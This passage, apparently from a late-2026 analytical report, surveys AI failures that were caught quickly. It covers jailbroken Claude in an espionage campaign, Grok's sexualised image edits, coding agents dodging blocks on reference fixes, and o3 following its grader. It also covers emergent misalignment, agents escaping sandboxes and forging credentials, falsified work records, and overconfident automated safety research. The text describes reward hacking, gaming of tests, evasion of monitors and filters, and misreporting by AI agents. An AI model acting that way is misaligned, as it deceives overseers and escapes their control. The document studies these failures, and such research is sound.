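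The best-documented example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work and used it to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. If people's share of the work stayed the same as the campaign grew, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks as without AI. This uplift differs from that in the laboratory trial because these attackers presumably already knew how to hack and gained mainly speed and scale.

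Claude was unreliable. Its output sometimes listed stolen passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of the campaign. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it has some interest in showing that attackers use AI too, but the account is also embarrassing for the company because its own model carried out the attacks.

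Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. That is fast for an espionage case, since intruders often go unnoticed for months, but it was too slow for the organisations the attackers had already entered. Banning an account stops further attacks from it, and victims can replace stolen passwords, but neither measure removes the attackers' copies of stolen documents.

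This campaign was one of many cases. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or roughly two a day. Like other incident counts, this figure doesn't measure how common misuse is. Anthropic found that high-risk attackers differed from the rest in how well they coordinated the model's work, and no longer in technical skill.

A jailbreak can do more harm when the model is newer. Forkast reports that the security laboratory Irregular confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software and mobile devices. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair such weaknesses first. They have an advantage if they get access to the model before attackers can jailbreak it, but that advantage shrinks if the jailbreak takes only six hours.

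Feedback is also better for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Attacked companies have their own logs and security staff, as Hugging Face did, so they may discover misuse that the developer missed. People can survive the damage from most cyberattacks, which gives developers and defenders more chances to learn from them. But the victim usually sees only an intruder, so unless the developer also finds the attacker's conversation with the model, nobody may learn that a jailbroken model was involved or which safeguard failed.

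## Why do failures that are noticed quickly persist or return?

Some known faults persist because the company that could remove them benefits from them, or because other people bear the harm. Others return because developers block one form of the behaviour without removing the model's tendency towards it. A fix can also confine a fault to situations that nobody tests. Developers have substantially reduced many faults, but they have rarely checked whether the improvement lasts.

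### A fault that users wanted

On 29 December 2025, the social network X added a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Users could ask Grok's public account to put a woman in a bikini or remove her clothes, and the account would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

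Between that day and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, also counted images of men and children, so its estimate was higher, at about 3 million over a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

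The group also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. That figure comes from 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

People noticed within days that Grok was sexualizing images of women and children. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The chatbot itself answers users from that account, so it isn't clear that anyone at xAI had approved the promise. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that governments around the world were objecting by 6 January. That same day, X's head of product announced that the company had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

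X introduced its first restriction on 8 or 9 January (sources differ), limiting the feature to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still undress people, and anyone could still do it for free on Grok's website (Futurism, 2026). On 14 January, according to a report carried by Newswav, X added technical limits meant to stop Grok's X account from putting real people in revealing clothing for any user. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that outside that account, Grok would block such images only where they were illegal. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that the X account still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still produced sexual images in private.

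Over the nine days, Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it would have posted about a million between the promise of urgent fixes and the first restriction.

Nobody has shown that X delayed the fix because of engagement or revenue. But once X had removed the feature for most users, engineering difficulty could hardly explain why subscribers kept it. X may have thought that paying users would be easier to identify if they broke the law, or it may have wanted to keep a feature people would pay for. Neither X nor xAI responded to Conger and colleagues' request for comment.

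OpenAI restored GPT-4o because some subscribers liked it, and the people at risk were mostly those same users. Grok's image-editing feature harmed people other than the users who enjoyed it. A woman who found an altered photo of herself had no subscription to cancel, so she had to rely on regulators, the press and public anger to put pressure on xAI. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and X tightened its limits about two weeks after launching the feature. This suggests that outside pressure can fix some problems that commercial incentives don't, though here the fix covered only the most public version of the product.

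### Blocking one route to the answer

Coding agents often train on bugs that programmers have already fixed. The agent receives the project as it was before the fix and has to find the fix itself. But the project's version history may include later versions that contain the fix, and the agent can read them with a single command.

The Qwen Team knew about this problem and removed the obvious links to later versions before training. But as training went on and the agents became more capable, they started reconnecting their copy of the project to GitHub, the website that hosted the original, or downloading the history with other tools, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team didn't want to cut off the internet entirely, because agents also needed it to install software and read documentation.

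Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network access, such as "curl". It also told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting agents' records by hand, the team concluded that it had "effectively eliminated" the cheating.

That may be true of the tasks the team inspected. Blocked attempts earn no reward, so further training should also make them rarer. But the rule matches only certain words, and an agent could avoid it by writing a program that assembles the web address from pieces. Any attempt the rule misses still earns the full reward.

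Other teams found that agents could get the answer from other places. *AuraForge* (2026) first hid only the changes in the project's history that contained the reference solution. Agents continued to exploit the rest of the history, because programmers usually build a feature through many separate changes. *AuraForge* then deleted the whole history and blocked internet access. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents also copied working code from build folders and duplicate copies of the project, so the team removed those too.

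This could be ordinary iterative progress. A training environment contains a limited number of copies of the answer, and a team can solve the problem there by deleting them all. Doing the same on a customer's computer is much harder, because the agent needs access to real files and services to be useful.

### What a model learns about its grader

A model that aims to do what its developers want and a model that aims only to satisfy its grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The study, which is the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment that Rogero cites, used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run.

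The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, they swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the task. If a model ignores the grader, the documents about the grader should make little difference.

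| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader's preferences were. The pattern also appeared on average across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, although it was stronger in some tests than in others. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences after training that deliberately taught it to reward hack.

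These versions of o3 came from a run intended to improve capabilities and had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. They still help explain why a fix might fail. Suppose a developer notices the broken promises and penalises them. A model that follows its grader would learn that this grader rewards honesty, and its rate of broken promises could fall from 87% towards 9%. The developer would see an improvement, but the model would still be doing whatever it expected the grader to reward, and could break promises again in a task where it expected a different grader.

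Højmark and colleagues argue that the usual remedy, training on a wider range of situations, may not solve this. A model that correctly guesses what each grader will score highly gets the same reward as a model with the right aims, so training cannot favour one over the other.

### A harmless habit that kept coming back

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" shows how a fault can pass from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the company first saw the pattern clearly after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company didn't find this especially alarming. It looked again after an even bigger rise with GPT-5.4 and found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses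 as in the rest.

OpenAI applied the reward that favoured mentions of creatures only when training the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in responses with that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. Reusing the model's responses as training data then strengthened the tendency.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed it mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions, but the habit remained. The company also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the mentions.

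Cheating is harder to filter out of training data than goblins, which are harmless and can be found by searching for one word. Very little cheating needs to get through. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that open-weight models trained on another model's examples learned to cheat when as few as 1% of the examples contained cheating, and that the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. The test environment was deliberately simple, so the threshold may differ elsewhere. If it is similar, even a good filter might not be enough. For example, if 10% of the examples contain cheating and a filter removes nine-tenths of those, about 1.1% of the remaining examples still contain it.

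### Good behaviour in chats, bad behaviour at work

Teaching a model one bad habit can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reward hacking can have the same effect. Their models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, in a training process like the one Anthropic uses for its products. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and the grader saw only the answer. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

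The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

The safety training probably worked best in situations that resembled its own prompts. An agent halfway through a programming task sees files, error messages and test results, which look more like the setting where the model learned to cheat than like those prompts. A developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was gone, much as Wentworth predicted.

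Penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can also teach it to hide its intentions while it keeps cheating. Models sometimes disguise cheating even without that pressure. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training four open-weight models on coding tasks. Telling them not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, and their reasoning often described the cheating as a safeguard against cheating. One of these models could still identify the tricks as reward hacks.

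### Giving the model permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is one of the more successful remedies. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then remove this instruction when people use the model. The model may still cheat during training, but it is no longer disobeying anyone by doing so.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think inoculation prompting works because a model learns from its original training text to associate cheating with being untrustworthy in general. Permission to cheat breaks that association, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar, because the rules allow it. In their experiments, the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

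Dubiński and colleagues tested what misalignment remains after such fixes. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmful examples, applied several remedies, and asked simple questions such as how to make money quickly. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the harmful examples, such as a request to format the answer as a computer program. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

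| Remedy | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mix ordinary chats into the training data, with 90% still insecure code (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Train on 10,000 examples of good chat after the insecure code (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Explain during training that the insecure code is for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour depends on the cue. When a cue is present, the behaviour is as broad as before, extending beyond code. Training on good chats afterwards left much less misalignment than the other two remedies did, but it still left some, whereas the original model gave no misaligned answers.

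Inoculation prompting can leave the same kind of problem. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in the same format as those examples, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. When researchers added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and then tested the model without it, the claims mostly disappeared. But they rose to nearly 100% when the instruction was restored, and some models also made them when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

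The results look better under conditions closer to Anthropic's. In the Hitler experiment, the model learned from answers it hadn't written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. When the prompt again included the exact training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own.

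Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although the rate also fell to 6.3% with only the empty reasoning markers. Anthropic's models train on their own attempts and write out their reasoning, so they may have a smaller version of this problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested only small-scale training on examples, and it isn't known how much conditional misalignment remains after full reinforcement learning.

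Developers may be able to search for some of the cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal activity that different prompts produce in a model. Prompts whose activity was closer to that of the inoculation prompt were better at bringing back the suppressed behaviour, and similarity in activity predicted this effect better than similarity in wording. A developer knows which inoculation prompt it used, so it can look for other prompts that produce similar activity. If harmful examples got into the training data by accident, the developer may not know what to look for.

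Another remedy tries to change what a model believes about cheating. Researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped the model could then learn to cheat without misbehaving in other ways, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that the documents did not prevent this emergent misalignment.

### Repairs that worked

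Some repairs have gone better. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked its coding agent from looking up the correct fix in both stages of training. When the developers later removed the block, the agent's scores fell slightly instead of rising. They believe the agent had never learned to use the shortcut well enough to benefit from it. Because the agent had tried to use the shortcut, the result doesn't show that it had no inclination to cheat, but the block seems to have stopped a weak inclination from becoming a useful skill.

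Xiaomi tried to change the behaviour more directly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes having the model reflect on its faulty reasoning in cases where it had cheated, then training it on a corrected version. Xiaomi says this improved the model's alignment, but the company also cleaned up the training environments and audited the model throughout, so it is hard to tell how much the corrected examples would have achieved alone.

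The broadest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study carried out partly at Anthropic. AI agents tried to repair ten known failures in small open-weight models, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and reward hacking. Teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the results.

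The agents had to improve three to five different tests of each failure. For each test, the study measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the repair had covered:

*share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)*

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. For two tests, that is the square root of the product of the two shares. If a repair closes half the gap on one test and none on the other, the ordinary average is 25% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't get a good score by fixing only the most visible form of a failure.

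For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods reduced almost all the failures in longer, open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the gains did not carry over in this way.

Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. The study also identified cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

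This is good evidence that developers can reduce many known faults quickly without just hiding them from one test, but it doesn't show that the faults stay reduced. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that increased o3's attention to its grader. Agents also need a reliable test for a fault before they can work on it in this way.

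### When a quick fix makes feedback slower

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of conversations. A tester would expect to see the problem within about five conversations. Now suppose the developer's fix works except when a conversation contains a particular cue, which occurs in one conversation in 10,000. If the model still misbehaves in 20% of those, the problem would appear in one conversation in 50,000, and a tester who ran 1,000 ordinary conversations would have only about a 2% chance of seeing it.

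If the product handled a million conversations a day, about 20 would show the problem on the first day. This would still be a fast-feedback failure, but 20 strange replies are easy to dismiss as isolated mistakes, especially if the developer has just announced a fix. People could therefore take months to recognize the problem.

The fix creates a full slow-feedback problem if the cue that still triggers the failure rarely occurs until much later. For example, a model might behave well in chats and small coding tasks but misbehave once customers start letting it run a whole computer system. A model that follows its grader might change its behaviour only when its input suggests that nobody is grading it. In both cases, people could use the model for months or years before the fault appeared.

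Failures are most likely to persist or return when developers test a fix on the same kind of situation they used to train it. Chen and colleagues' hidden tests and larger models are a partial safeguard, and so is finding the cause, as OpenAI did with the goblins, but neither covers situations the developer hasn't thought of.

If AI systems do more of this research, developers may find it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. If tests stop detecting a fault even though the fault remains, developers will probably stop working on it, and the next sign of it will have to come from users or an accident.

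## Could a fast-feedback failure be decisive?

No failure described so far was decisive. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, Hugging Face shut out its intruders, and the people who investigate such failures could still do their work. A later failure could be decisive in three ways. A single attack or accident could do irreversible harm before anyone could respond. Models' tendency to cheat could carry over to more capable systems with wider access, until people lost control of them. Or developers could do safety research with models that flatter people and overstate their own success, and so wrongly conclude that they had solved problems that give slow feedback.

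Each outcome requires several steps, and its probability is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened. If four steps each have a one in three chance, the outcome has a chance of about 1.2%. Strong evidence for the early steps can't make the outcome likely if the last step is very improbable. But even a 1.2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe would justify a great deal of work.

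### A single irreversible event

For misuse or an agent's own action to be decisive at one stroke, four things must happen:

1. An attacker gets dangerous help from a model, or an agent gets dangerous access by itself.
2. The attack works.
3. It does its damage before anyone can stop it.
4. The damage is irreversible on the scale of a society.

There is good evidence that attackers can get help from AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and violent groups already use such systems. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* describes University of Cambridge research which found that militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices.

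It is much less clear whether a biological attack would work, since the largest laboratory trial found that models from mid-2025 gave beginners little help with the physical work. Better evidence is hard to get. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, points out that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, says scientists don't agree on how much risk AI poses in biology.

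Some attacks could do serious damage before anyone can respond. A pathogen can spread before doctors recognize it, and one flaw in common software can expose a huge number of computers at once. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed such a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much popular web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used it to run their own code on affected systems. OpenAI found the flaw while its agents were testing its defences, and Brotli's maintainers released a corrected version. If criminals had found it first with a similar agent, they could have attacked before anyone else knew the flaw existed.

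The last step of the argument is the weakest. In 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve gas, on Tokyo commuter trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Covid-19 killed millions. Both irreversibly harmed their victims, but governments, courts and scientists could still respond. To be decisive, an AI-assisted attack would have to be far worse than either, or destroy people's ability to respond.

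Not all experts who worry about AI and biology predict anything that extreme. Relman fears that one "screw-up" could destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine, which would take years to repair. That would make later failures harder to correct, but it wouldn't be permanent. Jason Hausenloy, of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, thinks the next year could bring "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". He gives no probability, and such an incident wouldn't necessarily cripple a society for good.

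### From cheating to loss of control

Cheating can lead to loss of control only if it persists in more capable models and those models have enough access to do serious damage. The models must also act against the people overseeing them, and people must be unable to stop them.

The habit has continued despite several fixes. There is also some evidence that it becomes more troublesome as models become more persistent. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. A newer model, which can work towards an objective for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

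Agents can also build on access that others have gained. Axios reported that in a separate test run, in the same period as the Hugging Face attack, a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. The model didn't have to repeat the earlier break-in, so what an agent has done can remain dangerous after its run ends.

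Developers themselves may be at the most immediate risk of losing control of a model, long before they release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model inside a company might start running copies of itself without permission, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, which would be too late to catch either.

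The evidence that agents would act against their overseers is mixed. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An agent would also need a motive to exploit such a weakness. The agents in the July attack falsified some records of their work, apparently to fool an automated scorer. An agent pursuing only a high score on one task has a reason to interfere with the scoring, but no obvious reason to keep power once the task is over.

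Christiano replies that disabling the scorers can also raise a score, and that a capable model might try this if it expected to get away with it. The experiments on o3 are consistent with this worry, since the model paid increasing attention during training to what its grader would reward. But the experiments measured broken promises and choices about code, which are very different from resisting shutdown.

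The final step, that people couldn't regain control, has the least evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own machines, so the company could stop them by shutting down the model, although finding every version took more than a week. To escape permanently, agents would need computers outside the developer's control, a way to keep those computers running, and the ability to defeat repeated attempts to remove the agents.

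OpenAI later tested part of this by having teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no escape route that was both trivial for agents to exploit and hidden from its monitors. That does not rule out an undetected escape by a more determined or more capable agent. But an agent that reached the internet unnoticed would still have to do much more before nobody could remove it.

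### Safety research that overstates its success

When a model habitually overstates its work, the problem can be obvious within minutes on a task with a clear test. It could do much more damage if developers use the model to study problems that have no clear test. For this failure to be decisive, AI systems would have to do much of the safety research and present bad work as good. Reviewers would have to accept that work, and developers would then have to rely on it for a system whose failure they couldn't repair.

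Researchers have already had to hand some of this work to AI agents. The outside investigators of the July attack relied on agents for much of their analysis. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents also tended to side with those they were studying, much as a sycophantic safety researcher would, but in this case the human investigators noticed and warned their readers.

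In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes current models as seeking apparent success, meaning work that looks finished and correct. He expects this to persist mainly on tasks that are hard to check. If training rewards answers that a reviewer approves, a wrong answer that convinces the reviewer scores as highly as a right one. This is how user ratings came to favour flattery in ChatGPT.

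In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, where an experiment can show whether a method works, from conceptual research, where people mostly have to judge arguments, such as one about how a model much more capable than any existing one would behave. He sees some hope in starting with the empirical work and using its results to make it safer to automate the conceptual work.

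He also thinks it quite possible that research to make AI more capable is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. A company can measure capability by what its systems produce or earn, and try again if an experiment fails. For alignment, people may have to rely on their own judgement, and a mistake with a sufficiently powerful system might leave nobody able to try again.

An example with invented numbers shows what more convincing agents could do. Suppose agents propose 1,000 fixes for a fault, 100 of them work, and reviewers accept every one that works.

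| | Reviewers accept 20% of the bad fixes | Reviewers accept 60% of the bad fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Good fixes accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Bad fixes accepted | 180 | 540 |
| Share of accepted fixes that work | 36% | 16% |

With the more convincing agents, researchers would seem to make more than twice as much progress but would have no more working fixes.

Reviewers can still catch bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the papers.

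These rejections count against the idea that people will simply accept whatever agents produce. But there were only two, and the reviewers had already worked on the same questions, which made mistakes easier for them to notice. In new safety research, nobody has done the work beforehand. Agents do better where there are good tests, as in the experiments that repaired ten known faults in small models. The danger is greatest when a question has neither a good test nor a reviewer who knows the answer.

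The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that a false result would get past everyone who could challenge it. Rival companies, outside evaluators and later experiments all offer chances to find a mistake. If three independent reviewers each miss 20% of bad results, all three miss only 0.8%. But if they all rely on the same model to check the work and share its blind spot, together they could miss almost 20%.

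It is also hard to measure how often this step happens, because a false result that everyone accepts looks just like a true one. Rejected results leave a record of the errors reviewers caught, but even a long list of those wouldn't show how many they missed.

### Visible failures as warning shots

An optimist can answer that visible failures protect people. A warning shot is a visible, survivable failure that leads people to act against a larger one, so more warning shots should leave people better prepared. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet" (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, 2026). He added that such incidents could be major within the next couple of years unless companies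 and governments did more to secure the systems.

His warning depends on how quickly people respond to failures compared with how quickly AI systems become more capable. Suppose there are 100 visible failures a year and one in 1,000 is decisive. That would be an average of 0.1 decisive failures a year, and people would almost certainly see some survivable ones first. If the share of failures that are decisive then doubled every year as systems became more capable, the same 100 failures would include an average of 1.6 decisive ones after four years. People would have to halve the number of failures every year just to keep the danger constant.

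### What lasted after the break-ins

The response to the 2026 break-ins was quick and expensive by commercial standards. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs when it announced the pause on 18 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

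These measures didn't prevent another escape at OpenAI. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. When staff saw similar signs in May and June, they let the work continue, and OpenAI now accepts that some of those signs "could have triggered an earlier response". So the company seems to have learned to take them more seriously.

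The September pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October. A short pause can still be useful if developers fix something during it. OpenAI blocked internet access during training, repaired the flaws its agents had found and improved its ability to shut models down. It says it has also patched the weaknesses METR and Redwood Research found in its production safeguards. The two organisations hadn't verified those patches when they published their findings on 22 October.

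OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of its leading model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November. This is a significant change from April 2025, when the company released a ChatGPT update despite its testers' doubts. Withholding a model is also the response most likely to lose OpenAI customers, since rivals can release their own models in the meantime.

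Outside evaluators have been a more mixed success. In September, Altman promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

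That is much more access than outsiders usually get, but less than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

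The publication rules are also stricter than they first appear. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

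Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs are less likely to point evaluators towards a problem.

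Anthropic's stated commitments go further. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The promise has therefore lasted at both companies, though in a weaker form at one. Both programmes will be easier to judge once the evaluators have published something that a company would have preferred to keep private.

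### How governments responded

The main American response was a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the accord provides for internal controls, independent audits and company board oversight, and that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

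The accord was still active in December, although the companies had yet to carry out most of it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines. The companies are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal controls in place and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance. Missing these deadlines may embarrass a company, but the accord gives nobody the power to fine it.

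Authorities with legal powers have also acted. The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, and European law allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, as Liu (2026) reports in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither the inquiry nor the lawsuit has produced a penalty, but a company can't end either as easily as it can drop a voluntary promise.

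The warning shots changed behaviour. The pauses ended within weeks, but the tighter security, the outside assessments and the delay to one model lasted at least until December. Most of these responses aim to contain and monitor agents. They are well suited to preventing cheating from growing into loss of control, because that is the danger the break-ins revealed.

Containment isn't a complete remedy even for that, because some tests need internet access, such as one Anthropic disclosed on 10 October, in which it asked Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Liu reports that the instructions restricted some actions but didn't mention submitting forms, and that the police website's spam filter blocked the message.

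Warning shots are less dependable for the other two dangers. The Irish Times reported that the break-ins made people more worried about biological threats, but a biological attack might come without a survivable incident first to serve as a warning. Corrupted safety research gives even less warning, because a false result that everyone accepts looks like good news.

### Would the real cause be a slower problem?

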